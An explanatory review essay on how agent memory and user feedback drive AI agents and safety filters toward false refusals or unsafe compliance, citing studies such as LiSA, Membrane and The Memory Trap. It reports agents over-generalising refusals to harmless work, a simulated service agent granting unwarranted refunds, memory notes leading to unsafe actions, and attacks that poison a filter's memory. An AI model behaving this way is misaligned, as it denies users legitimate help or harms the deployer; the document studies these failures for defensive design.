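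The experiment suggests that a stored refusal makes an agent less willing to do similar harmless tasks, but it doesn't show that a bad result started the reluctance. It also doesn't test the last two links of the four-link chain, because no agent found out what would have happened if it had accepted a harmless request that it refused. So we can't tell whether missing feedback would keep false refusals going, or whether supplying that feedback would end them.

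In an invented example of that feedback, an agent has ten records of harmless requests of the same kind, nine completed and one declined. For each new request, it picks one of its records at random, does the same thing, and stores a new record of what it did. Across many such agents, the average refusal rate stays at 10%. But early choices push some agents away from that average, and in the long run about one in 13 declines more than a quarter of these requests.

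Now suppose that one completed request in ten goes wrong by bad luck, and that the agent then stores advice to decline such requests. If r is the current share of records that favour declining, the chance that the next record also favours declining is

p = r + 0.1(1 − r)

This is always higher than r unless every record already favours declining. After 990 more requests, an average of 43% of the records favour declining, although the requests are as harmless as before. A completed request can, through bad luck, produce a record that favours declining, but a declined request never produces one that favours accepting. If the agent also learned how each declined request would have gone, 90% of new records would favour accepting, and the share that favour declining would stay near 10%.

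Real agents get some feedback when they decline a request, because users complain or explain why they need it. The account manager might object and show proof of permission. But a complaint alone is weak evidence that a request was harmless, since someone with bad intentions can complain too.

The earlier comparison of selective and full feedback, with its control for the number of results, would also work here if every copy of the agent started with the same stored refusals and received harmless requests that resemble them. If false refusals fell only among the copies that learned how declined requests would have gone, the missing feedback had been sustaining the false refusals. If false refusals also fell when the agent stopped retrieving old refusals for loosely similar requests, over-generalisation would explain at least part of the problem.

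### Successful tasks crowd out reasons to refuse

Whether memory makes an agent bolder or more cautious depends partly on which experiences it stores. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a programming agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and collected strategies over three rounds of fixing software bugs. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before it collected the strategies, and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

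By these figures, the agent neither refused nor successfully carried out about a quarter of the requests, so a fall in refusals doesn't mean an equal rise in harm. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) gives a clearer example. When asked directly for harmful help, GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of the time, while DrugAgent, an agent built on it, explicitly refused 8.7% of the time. Yet the agent's attack success rate was slightly lower, at 1.3% compared with 2.7%.

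Systems that keep only what worked will tend to store advice about how to act, because success on a harmless task rarely depends on knowing when to refuse. *TAME* (2026) warns that selecting memories by task reward alone can fill a system with unsafe shortcuts that score well. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents that refined their stored skills over 100 steps, using feedback from harmless tasks only. Their performance on such tasks rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, but they also carried out more harmful requests.

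A single good result can also change an agent's behaviour a lot. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds and tested its safety every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. At the next test, in round 60, its safety had collapsed, apparently because it had learned to link refunds with high ratings. This was one simulated run, with ten requests per test, so it doesn't show how often such a collapse happens.

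The refund example is almost the opposite of the hot stove effect. An agent that overrates an option should find out by using it, but this agent's feedback came from customers, who were happy to get their money back. Their ratings didn't reflect the company's loss, so the agent could keep granting refunds without ever learning that they were a mistake.

Removing unsafe experience may also remove useful experience. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested a method for making stored skills safer and found that it also reduced the agents' success on ordinary tasks. A revised version recovered most of this loss. It lowered the attack success rate in new sessions by 16.0 percentage points and success on ordinary tasks by 1.3 points.

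### How one remark becomes a general rule

The same kind of memory can make an agent reckless or too strict, depending on what the memory records. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models write notes during harmless conversations, then loaded those notes into new sessions. In one experiment, the model did a small chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user told it to stop asking for confirmation. The later tasks had much higher stakes, and each included a reason to check with the user before acting.

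In another experiment, the user described being harmed by feedback that missed errors, for example by failing an exam after someone approved their work. The model wrote a note about this and later reviewed 40 of the user's arguments, all of them sound. The table shows the results for four Claude models. The figures for unsafe actions come from everyday tasks.

| Model | Unsafe actions, no memory | Unsafe actions, note about not asking | Sound arguments rejected, note about missed errors |
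|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 39.1% | 64.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 57.6% | 60.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 16.1% | 45.8% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 4.8% | 53.9% |

Without a note, no model rejected more than 4% of the sound arguments. The note about not asking hardly affected Fable 5, but the note about missed errors led it to reject more than half of the sound arguments. A developer who tests only whether memory makes a model reckless could therefore miss that memory makes it too strict.

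The experiment shows that a stored note can make a model too strict, but not that the strictness lasts because the model avoids something. The note about missed errors resembles the start of the hot stove effect, since a bad experience leads to greater strictness. However, the bad experience was the user's, and it was unrelated to the arguments the model later rejected. Rejecting an argument is also different from refusing a task.

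Liang and colleagues compared 599 notes that models had written about confirmation with the users' original instructions, and found that 93% of the notes gave broader permission than the instructions did. For example, a remark made during one clean-up became a rule for all future sessions. A refusal could broaden in the same way, from "decline this export because the requester has no permission" to "decline requests to export customer data".

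*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) tries to prevent this by telling the model to state the condition under which something failed, on the grounds that a bare "X does not work" bans X everywhere. This is sensible, but careful wording may not be enough. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, notes rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of cases, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. The models evidently extended even a limited permission to tasks it didn't cover.

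Another approach is to change how the agent treats its memories. Shao and colleagues told their programming agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself. Refusals of malicious requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The instruction might also make an agent less likely to copy an old refusal, but Shao and colleagues tested it only on memories that had made agents less safe.

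### Lessons and full histories can have opposite effects

Sun and colleagues found that harmless work can also make agents more cautious. In their main experiment, agents completed up to 20 harmless tasks before receiving a harmful request in the same conversation, and all seven models became safer. Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to 5.7% of harmful requests at the start of a conversation and 57.8% after 20 harmless tasks. For the larger Gemma 4 model, the figure rose from 82.9% to 91.8%. The models remained about as good at using tools, so they had not simply stopped acting.

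The agents in the two studies saw their past work in different forms, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding. Sun and colleagues left the whole conversation in place, while ReasoningBank condenses past work into advice on how to complete tasks. When Sun and colleagues replaced the agents' own replies with random text, the models still became safer, so the benefit came mostly from seeing a series of ordinary requests. They suspect that these requests make a model behave more like a careful agent. Another possibility is that a harmful request stands out more after 20 ordinary ones.

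Liang and colleagues compared the two forms more directly by giving some models the full transcript of the earlier conversation instead of the note. For Sonnet 4.6, unsafe actions in everyday tasks fell from 79.0% with the note to 33.7% with the transcript. For Opus 4.8, the rates were almost the same, at 16.1% with the note and 17.0% with the transcript. Both forms made every model less safe than having no memory. Full histories therefore don't always make agents more cautious, and what happened in the conversation also matters. In these transcripts, a user asked the agent not to check, which didn't happen in Sun and colleagues' ordinary tasks.

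How an agent reacts to its own past refusals may also depend on the model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) found that after refusing a large request, Claude Opus 5 became more likely to grant a smaller version of it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro became less likely to.

### Tracking false refusals over time

Existing tests cover only parts of the process by which an agent might slowly come to refuse too much. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that models refused more often as 20-prompt conversations went on, and attributed this to the models losing track of the context. It didn't test a memory that carries refusals into later sessions. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured the opposite change, in which an agent first refuses a harmful request and later gives in. Mistral Large 3 gave in after 60% of its initial refusals, compared with 8% for Claude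 Opus 4.6.

Short tests can also miss the drawbacks of a safety measure. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, discusses a defence that at first lowered success on harmless tasks only from 58.4% to 58.0%. But success on later tasks, where agents could have reused what they had stored, fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A safety memory doesn't have to have this drawback, and the one in *Membrane* (2026) even reduced false refusals.

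To check whether an agent is becoming too cautious, a developer could keep a fixed list of harmless requests that resemble ones the agent has refused, such as exports requested by people with permission. The developer would also keep a fixed list of harmful requests. Every week, the developer would test a temporary copy of the agent on both lists, then delete the copy so that the test didn't add to the agent's memory. Giving the same test to a second copy with an empty memory would show how much of any change came from the stored records rather than from an update to the model.

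## Safety filters that learn from reported mistakes

Companies often put a *safety filter*, a separate model that allows or refuses each request, in front of an agent. If the filter allows a harmful request, someone may notice the damage, but if it refuses a harmless one, the refusal looks just like a correct one in the filter's records unless somebody reports it.

Learning theorists call this situation *apple tasting*, because you have to bite an apple to find out whether it is good. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) gives the example of a spam filter that moves messages to a folder the user usually doesn't read, so nobody confirms that they were spam. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) describes one remedy, which is to let some rejected items through at random. This does little harm with email, but a safety filter would sometimes let through a request that does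 real harm, so its designers have reason to look for feedback elsewhere.

### Rules that need several reports

In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that learns from users' reports. It stores what it learns as written rules and works in daily rounds:

1. For each request, the system retrieves stored rules that seem relevant, and the filter reads them before it decides. If it has no usable rule, it decides as it would without a memory.
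2. Users report mistakes and give the decision that the filter should have made.
3. At the end of the day, a larger model reads the new reports and writes up to three *broad rules*, each of which recommends allowing or refusing some type of request.
4. The system merges broad rules that say nearly the same thing and adds up the evidence for them.
5. It sorts all past reports into groups of similar cases. If a group contains both requests that the filter should have allowed and requests that it should have refused, the system writes *local rules* about what separates them.

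For example, colleagues may share information to coordinate routine work, but not a client's insurance details with someone who doesn't need them. A single broad rule about sharing information would get one of these cases wrong.

The system doesn't use a broad rule until it has enough evidence. It counts the reports that support the rule (s) and those that contradict it (c), and calculates

confidence = the 5% quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

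The Beta distribution describes how likely each possible accuracy of the rule is, given these counts. The 5% quantile is a cautious estimate, since there is a 95% chance that the true accuracy is higher. The filter receives the rule only if the rule's confidence is at least 0.55. One supporting report gives a confidence of 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61, so a rule needs five reports if none contradicts it. With one contradiction, it needs about seven. A lesson that rests on one failure, like the deployment agent's warning, would therefore stay unused.

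However, the way the system counts reports weakens this protection. A new rule gets credit for every report from that day that calls for the same decision, whatever the report was about. If users report five wrongly allowed requests in one day, a new rule that bans something only one of those requests involved still starts with five supports, and the filter can use it the next morning.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on simulated streams of 50 or 60 requests a day, for five or ten days. Two of the three tests were about privacy, and the third was AgentHarm. The table shows the final scores on separate requests, and a perfect score is 1. The last two columns show the scores when the researchers reversed some of the reports at random.

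| Filter | All reports correct | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Retrieves similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only, adapted from ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

The evidence requirement mattered most when reports were unreliable. When 20% of reports were reversed, removing the requirement lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854. When reports were correct, removing it hardly changed the average score, but removing the local rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931.

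The macro-F1 score combines wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, and Kim and colleagues don't report them separately. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a filter that wrongly refused 20 and made no other mistakes would score the same as one that wrongly allowed 20. However, both of the broad rules they print recommend *allowing* something. One of them, with 170 supports and two contradictions, permits people in confidential jobs to share public information. The filter had evidently been refusing such requests and learned from reports to stop. This is good evidence that feedback on refused requests can correct unwarranted caution, but users in the simulation reported every mistake of either kind.

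### When one kind of mistake goes unreported

In a hypothetical example, a filter wrongly allows 100 requests to export customer data and wrongly refuses 100 others. Users report 30% of the wrongly allowed requests, because a leak causes visible trouble, but only 3% of the wrongly refused ones. The company therefore receives 30 reports that the filter was too lax and three that it was too strict. Although the filter made both mistakes equally often, 91% of the reports are evidence for refusing more requests.

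If the filter wrongly allows a requests and wrongly refuses b, the share of reports that call for more refusals is

0.30a / (0.30a + 0.03b)

This equals one half only when b is ten times a. So a company that adjusts its filter until it gets equal numbers of the two kinds of complaint will end up with ten false refusals for every harmful request it lets through. Some companies might want that trade-off, but here it results from users' reporting habits, not from a decision about how serious each mistake is.

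Collecting more reports makes the problem worse, because the company becomes more certain of the wrong conclusion. Suppose the system in *LiSA* has the rule "refuse requests to export customer data", with 30 supports and three contradictions. The rule's confidence is 0.79, well above the threshold. If users had reported all 200 mistakes, the rule's confidence would be only 0.44 and the system would never pass it to the filter. Requiring more evidence guards against rules based on too few reports, but it doesn't help when the missing reports are mostly of one kind.

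The rule would also be slow to disappear. It has 30 supports and 3 contradictions, and it drops below the threshold only when the contradictions reach 15. If people report 3% of false refusals, getting 12 more contradictions would take about 400 more false refusals, even if nobody sends another report supporting the rule.

Local rules offer some protection, because one report of a false refusal and one of a wrongly allowed request are enough for the system to detect that a group of cases is mixed. But it takes 23 similar false refusals to have an even chance of at least one report, compared with only two wrongly allowed requests.

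Kim and colleagues tested false reports by reversing some of the true ones. Their test doesn't cover this problem, because in the example every report is true but most of the false refusals are missing. They do acknowledge that real reports may be systematically unreliable, and that the evidence a rule collects depends partly on whether the filter was already using that rule.

A company that knew the two reporting rates could correct for them by giving each report of a false refusal ten times the weight. To estimate the rates, it could have people review a random sample of the filter's decisions, including refusals. Reviewers can read a refused request without the harm that letting it through might cause, though they may not have enough information to tell whether it was harmless. LiSA also allows a higher threshold for rules that recommend refusing, but Kim and colleagues don't claim to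 have shown that this controls the balance between the two errors.

### Who reports a false refusal

The rates of 30% and 3% are made up, and real ones could be very different. Email offers some evidence that 3% is too low for false refusals. *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to the website of Virus Bulletin, a security publication. It found that 52% regularly checked their spam folder for legitimate messages and only 12% never did. But readers of a security website are probably more careful than most people, and finding a message in the spam folder isn't the same as reporting it. A spam folder also keeps the blocked message, whereas a refused request leaves no result to inspect.

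Users wrongly flagged by a filter often have easier options than reporting the mistake. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide to OpenAI's programming agent Codex, tells these users to send a report, which it says helps tune the filter. It also suggests rewording the request, switching models, or applying for an access programme for security work. Any of these alternatives may solve the user's problem without informing OpenAI of the filter's mistake.

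Some users may not know that a filter has affected their request. OpenAI's *trusted access for cyber* warns that the company's safeguards may affect developers and security professionals while it adjusts them. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complains about false alarms and quotes a plan to notify people when the company is rerouting their requests. Without such a notice, a user might think the model had got worse.

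Even when reports arrive, a company may have good reason to distrust them. According to *Spam or ham?* (2011), spammers used large numbers of hijacked email accounts to vote that their own messages were "not spam". People who send harmful requests could similarly report correct refusals as mistakes. If a company responds by discounting all such reports, it also gives less weight to honest complaints about false refusals.

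The imbalance can also be reversed, with false refusals reported more often than wrongly allowed requests. Someone who gets help with a harmful request has no reason to report it, and the person harmed may never learn that a filter was involved. But an account manager who is refused a customer list may complain at once. If users reported 3% of wrongly allowed requests and 30% of false refusals, 91% of the reports in the example would be about false refusals and would push the filter to become laxer. Whether a filter that learns from reports becomes too cautious therefore depends on who notices each mistake and what they gain by reporting it.

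### Storing a harmless case next to each harmful one

In the live tests of *Membrane*, a second model, rather than users, reviewed every decision the filter made, including refusals, so the filter got feedback on requests it had refused. Replacing the reviewer's verdicts with the correct ones made little difference on the chatbot test.

Each entry in the memory describes a method of attack, the conditions for refusing, and similar requests that the filter should allow. The system writes each entry by comparing a harmful request with a harmless one. In one example, someone claims to be researching the wildlife trade and asks where traffickers in South Africa sell ivory undetected. The harmless request is about where to watch elephants legally. Because the filter had allowed the harmful request, the system wrote an entry about harmful requests presented as research, with an exception for legal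 elephant watching.

When a new request comes in, the system retrieves similar entries, a model discards those that don't apply, and the filter uses the rest to help it decide. The next table shows the results as the researchers added these parts one at a time. The chatbot test is HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the agent test is AgentHarm. Most of the harmful requests were disguised to get past a filter.

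| Memory | Chatbot: false refusals | Chatbot: harmful requests allowed | Agent: false refusals | Agent: harmful requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 52.8% | 14.3% | 36.2% |
| Past requests with the filter's verdicts | 1.9% | 42.4% | 12.7% | 30.3% |
| Entries on what to refuse | 13.7% | 15.5% | 27.3% | 18.7% |
| Entries with exceptions | 12.2% | 13.7% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| Exceptions based on a harmless partner | 3.7% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 22.3% |
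| The same, with irrelevant entries discarded | 3.9% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 21.7% |

Giving the filter a memory of what to refuse made it much better at stopping attacks, but tripled false refusals on the chatbot test and nearly doubled them on the agent test. Allowing exceptions helped only once the system had actual harmless requests to base them on. False refusals then fell to about their original level, and the filter kept most of its gain against attacks. The extra refusals look like over-generalisation rather than a hot stove effect, since none of this involved bad luck.

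The harmless partners in the chatbot test were easy to recognise, and human raters gave them an average harmfulness score of 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers therefore also used two outside test sets, XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, whose harmless requests deliberately resemble harmful ones. Without the memory, the filter refused 16.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 56.9% of those in OR-Bench-Hard. With the memory, it refused 9.1% and 33.5%, a reduction of more than 40% on each set. The filter blocked 89.5% of the harmful requests in XSTest without the memory and 89.7% with it. These harmful requests were plainly worded, so the result is little evidence of how well the filter blocks disguised attacks.

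Retraining a filter on attacks made it refuse far more harmless requests than giving it a memory did. When the researchers trained the same model on the examples that would otherwise have gone into the memory, leaving out one type of attack each time, it refused 52.5% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 94.1% of those in OR-Bench-Hard. A memory entry affects only the requests that retrieve it, while a change to the weights can affect every request. But some ordinary filters did better than the memory on these tests. LlamaGuard-3 refused only 2.8% and 18.7% of the harmless requests, though it also blocked fewer harmful ones (82.0%).

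Other results in *Membrane* are weaker. On the agent test, the filter allowed 43% to 53% of harmful tasks under the three hardest kinds of attack. With Qwen3-32B instead of the smaller Qwen3-8B, the false refusal rate on that test was 35% to 48%, compared with zero for the larger model without the filter.

False refusals also tended to rise while the system was learning. They had increased by the end of 11 of 12 live tests in which the system faced a type of attack it had never seen before. In the test with the largest increase relative to the starting rate, the share of harmless tasks the filter refused rose from 5.1% to 17.0%, while the share of harmful tasks it allowed fell from 73.9% to 34.5%.

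Whether that is a good trade depends on how common attacks are. The live tests contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks. If only one task in 100 were harmful, the same change would stop about 39 more harmful tasks in every 10,000 tasks but refuse about 1,180 more harmless ones. The actual number of harmless tasks refused would probably be lower, because the harmless tasks in AgentHarm look more like attacks than most everyday tasks do.

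False entries also seem to make this filter too strict more easily than too lax. In one test, an attacker with direct access to the memory added entries that described harmless requests as harmful, and false refusals rose from 10.8% to as much as 32.1%. Entries that described harmful requests as safe hardly changed how many attacks succeeded. Giving unverified entries a tenth of the normal weight prevented the rise in false refusals.

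### A robot that remembers only accidents

In *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences*, Zhao, Du and An (2026) got good results by giving a robot's planning system a memory of only unsafe commands and their consequences, such as pushing a vase and breaking it. The system compares each new command with these cases and blocks it if the match is close. It also turns repeated patterns into general rules, such as not pushing fragile things. Over 200 interactions, it condensed 78 stored cases into 12 rules.

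| Method | Safety rate | Task success | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety system | 52% | 98% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 78% | 89% | 11% |
| Memory of unsafe cases | 94% | 97% | 3% |

The memory thus made the robot much safer and barely reduced the number of tasks it completed, perhaps partly because a blocked command didn't end the task. When the system blocked a command to push a glass vase, it prompted the planner again, and the robot went around the vase.

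The result is still weak evidence that a filter can remember only harms without blocking much useful work. Zhao, Du and An call their experiments preliminary. They used one robot, 50 scenarios and ten initial violations, and their workshop slides give only overall percentages. These don't show how many scenarios were harmless, how much they differed, or how many resembled a stored accident. A rule against pushing fragile things blocks nothing useful if the other tasks involve driving down empty corridors. It could block a lot in a warehouse, where a robot may need to push a box of glasses gently onto a shelf. *Membrane* tested a memory of what to refuse, using harmless requests paired with harmful ones, and false refusals went up sharply.

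The robot's memory also changes after a single violation, whereas the filter in *LiSA* requires several reports. Learning from one violation makes sense when another could injure someone. But if the vase broke because it was already cracked, the robot would keep avoiding similar pushes and get no evidence that they were safe. The experiment didn't include such misleading accidents, so it doesn't show how long the mistake would last.

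A robot can sometimes remove a danger instead of avoiding the task. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put an apple on a dusty plate. A filter might block the action, but the paper's system has the robot wipe the plate first. The system checks whether each precaution worked and learns from both successes and failures. In simulated household tasks, this raised the rate of tasks completed safely by 30.3% with one model. It also avoids part of the feedback problem, because a robot that takes a precaution and carries out the task sees how it went, which it couldn't if it refused.

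## When trying an avoided option again is worth the risk

An agent that stopped using a tool after one failure can try it again to find out whether stopping was a mistake, but the second try may fail too. Whether the retry is worth the risk depends on how good the tool might still be, how many tasks remain, and how much harm a failure does.

### The price of a second try

In an invented example, an agent repeats the same kind of task. It has a safe tool that scores 0.45 per task and a new tool that scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails. The agent considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for the new tool, so its expected score is 1/2. Because that is higher than 0.45, the agent tries the new tool, but the tool fails.

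After this failure, the new tool's expected success rate is 1/3, so a greedy agent goes back to the safe tool and stays there. But the chance that the new tool is better is 0.55², or about 30%. If it is better, its success rate would be higher by 0.18 on average.

Suppose the agent tries the new tool once more and then sticks with whichever tool looks better. The retry earns 1/3 on average instead of 0.45, so it costs 0.117. With probability 1/3 it succeeds, which raises the expected rate to 1/2, and the agent switches and gains 0.05 on every later task. If it fails, the agent returns to the safe tool. With n tasks still to come after the retry, the retry pays if

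(1/3) × 0.05 × n > 0.117

so more than seven tasks must follow. This slightly undervalues the retry, because an agent that switched to the new tool could switch back if later results were poor. When the agent plans for that, five later tasks are enough. With only four, it should leave the new tool alone despite the 30% chance that the tool is better.

Even a small amount of harm changes the result. If every failure costs an extra 0.1, say for cleaning up, then one successful retry only brings the new tool level with the safe one, since 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. A single retry now gains nothing, however many tasks follow, and only a longer series of trials could pay. If the extra loss per failure is L, the chance that the new tool is still the better choice after one failure is

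(0.55 / (1 + L))²

This is 25% when L is 0.1, 7.6% when L is 1, and 0.25% when L is 10.

The agent's expectations before the first try also matter. Suppose it had expected the tool to work 90% of the time, with as much confidence as ten earlier results would give. After one failure, it would still expect the tool to work 9/11 of the time, or 82%, so even a greedy agent would use it again.

### Rules that bring a neglected tool back

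An exact calculation becomes impractical with many tools and changing tasks, so researchers have developed simpler rules for deciding when to explore. Four common ones would all make the agent in this case retry the new tool.

An agent with *random trials* picks a tool at random on a fixed share of tasks and makes the greedy choice on the rest. This is easy to build, but the agent's random picks include a hopeless tool as often as a promising one, no matter how long it runs.

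*Optimistic starting values* make an agent begin as if it had already seen the tool succeed. With two imaginary successes, the new tool's estimated success rate is 2/3 after one failure, 1/2 after two and 2/5 after three, at which point the agent gives up. The tool gets a few extra chances early on, but once the agent stops trying it, the agent won't notice if it is later repaired.

UCB1, the standard version of UCB, adds the bonus described earlier to each tool's average:

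index = average payoff + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of tasks so far, n is the number of times the agent has used the tool in question, and ln is the natural logarithm. After one failure of the new tool and three uses of the safe one, t is 4. The new tool's index is 0 + √(2 ln 4 / 1) = 1.67, and the safe tool's is 0.45 + √(2 ln 4 / 3) = 1.41, so the agent retries the new tool.

With Thompson sampling, the agent draws a random success rate from its current beliefs about the new tool and uses the tool if the draw is above 0.45. After one failure, it uses the new tool 30% of the time, which is also the chance, given its beliefs, that the new tool is better. A second failure lowers this to 17% and a third to 9%.

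The table compares the rules after one failure. The last column assumes that the new tool never works, and counts the first try.

| Rule | Tasks until the retry | Tries of a useless tool in 52 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | never retries | 1 |
| Random choice on 10% of tasks | 20 on average | 3.6 on average |
| Two imaginary successes | 1 | 3 |
| UCB1 | 4 | 10 |
| Thompson sampling | 3.3 on average | about 5 on average |

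None of these rules depends on how many tasks are left. On the last task, Thompson sampling would still retry the new tool 30% of the time, even though the agent could no longer use what it learned. The rules also leave out harm unless the developer subtracts it from the payoffs.

*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) compared most of these rules in a 500-round version of the button game. The greedy rule, UCB and Thompson sampling had suffix failures about as often as in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' study. Random trials had suffix failures in 23% of runs, fewer than the greedy rule but more than the other two. With five buttons and random choices on 10% of rounds, fewer than 1% of runs would miss the best button for the whole second half of the game, so the random trials in this test were presumably much rarer or became less frequent over time. A small language model, Llama-3.1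 8B, failed in 90% of runs when it always gave its most likely answer.

Their own method helped the model explore. It has the model list several possible actions at once, discards any that the agent has already taken in the same situation, and picks among the rest partly at random. With a version of this method adapted to the button game, Llama had no suffix failures in 20 runs. But the method is better suited to finding new tools than to retrying an old one, because it would discard a tool that had failed once.

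### Thompson sampling in words

A language model has no stored probability distribution to draw from. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, replaced it with a written description of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is. Their method, a form of *posterior sampling*, extends Thompson sampling to tasks with several steps and gives language models three jobs:

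1. One model reads the description and makes up a specific guess that fits it, for example that the new tool works 60% of the time.
2. Another chooses actions as if that guess were true.
3. A third updates the description after seeing the results.

In a 100-round game with five buttons, this method did slightly better than ordinary Thompson sampling when the first model's temperature was 1.2. At temperatures of 1 or below, the guesses often favoured the button with the most successes so far, so the agent behaved much like a greedy one. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) also warns that exploration driven purely by language can be sensitive to temperature, especially when rewards are noisy or there are many options.

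Another test comes closer to the hot stove effect. A swimmer starts at the lower end of a short river, where swimming downstream earns a reward of 0.005. The upper end offers a reward of 1, but each attempt to swim upstream has only a 35% chance of success. Chance failures led agents using Reflexion to abandon the better option and settle for the small reward, although Arumugam and Griffiths didn't measure what the agents believed about swimming upstream.

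Posterior sampling also failed at this task with GPT-4o, which had trouble keeping the description up to date. With o1-mini, a stronger reasoning model, posterior sampling did about as well as the classic algorithm, while Reflexion hardly improved. On a longer river, it had problems again because the model struggled to plan when the results of its actions were uncertain.

The description also must not rule out the truth. In a customer service test, GPT-4o listed possible causes of a customer's problem, and the agent sampled from that list. The method was far better than the alternatives when the researchers made sure the list included the true cause, but had no clear advantage when the list could omit it. Similarly, if an agent records as fact that a tool doesn't work, a model that makes guesses consistent with the agent's notes will never guess that the tool works. A note such as "one try,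 one failure" allows for that possibility.

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents posterior sampling as a reusable template for building agents. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, apply Thompson sampling to agents that remember earlier attempts at a task. They describe an "exploration collapse" in which such agents settle into a routine. In a small maze, a Reflexion agent kept taking a route to a reward of 40 and never found the reward of 80 that an agent without memory sometimes reached. The Reflexion agent avoided the room with the larger reward without having had a bad result there, so this isn't quite the hot stove effect.

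The system keeps a map of intermediate goals and records the number of attempts, the average reward and the variance of the rewards for each. It also adds goals that the agent could have pursued but never did. On the text game Zork1, the system scored 73.0 when it chose goals by Thompson sampling, 59.7 with UCB and 48.0 with random trials. The three methods ranked in the same order on two other games. Plain Reflexion, which has no map, scored 59.8 on Zork1, higher than the map with random trials. Each score averages only the last five of 50 attempts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

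However, the printed formula may not lead the agent to retry a new tool that has failed once. The system draws a random score around each goal's average, and the spread of the draws depends on the variance of past rewards. A single result has no variance, and neither do five identical failures. Unless the system assigns some minimum variance, the new tool's score would always be exactly 0, and the agent would never retry it.

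### Correcting the estimate with statistics

Instead of retrying the tool, one might try to correct the estimate with the data already available. A plain average tends to come out too low when bad starts lead to fewer tries. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* discusses a standard correction that gives more weight to results the agent was unlikely to collect:

estimate = (1/T) × Σ (result / chance of choosing the tool)

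The sum covers the tasks on which the agent used the tool, and T is the number of all tasks.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have two tasks and a tool that works 60% of the time. All of them use it on the first task. The 600 that succeed use it again on the second, while each of the 400 that fail has a 20% chance of retrying it. On average, 80 retry and 48 of them succeed. If each agent estimates the tool's success rate as the share of its own attempts that worked, the average estimate across all 1,000 agents is 50.4%, well below the true 60%.

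With reweighting, each success on a retry after a failure counts as five successes (1/0.2), because only one in five agents retried after failing. The average estimate over all agents is then exactly 60%. But the 48 agents that succeeded on such a retry each get an estimate of 250%, and the 352 agents with no successes still get 0%. Reweighting therefore helps a company that pools the records of many copies of an agent, but it doesn't help a single agent whose only record of the tool is a failure.

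Reweighting also requires that every agent kept some chance of choosing the tool. If the 400 agents never retried, there would be no results to give extra weight to, and the average estimate would be 48% with or without reweighting. UCB and greedy agents choose without randomness, so the method doesn't readily apply to them. With a language model, nobody usually knows how likely it was to choose a tool, but a developer could solve this by having a program trigger retries at random with a known probability.

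Even where the method works, its estimates vary a lot. In simulations with random trials, the average squared error of the reweighted estimates was 2.4 to 4 times that of plain averages. The paper's own method, which also accounts for how the agent chose, removed at least 82% of the bias with less error than the plain average. But it requires adding noise to the choices in advance, so it can't correct the bias in data that a greedy agent has already collected.

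### When a failure can't be undone

In the invented case, a failed retry costs the agent one task's earnings, and it can keep working. When a failure does permanent damage, such as deleting the only copy of a database or injuring someone, a lasting memory of the danger is worth having.

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied deep Q-networks, neural networks that learn from stored experience how valuable each action is. In one game, a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. The network soon learned to stay near the top without falling. Its recent data then contained hardly any falls, so as it kept learning, it forgot how bad they were. It went back to always walking uphill and fell again. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to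 keep hitting pedestrians to remember not to.

Adding a separate "fear model" worked, but training more often on stored accidents didn't help. The fear model keeps a permanent collection of situations that came shortly before an accident. It estimates the danger of each new situation, and the system subtracts a penalty from that situation's value. In the hill game, every network with a fear model permanently stopped falling within 14 runs.

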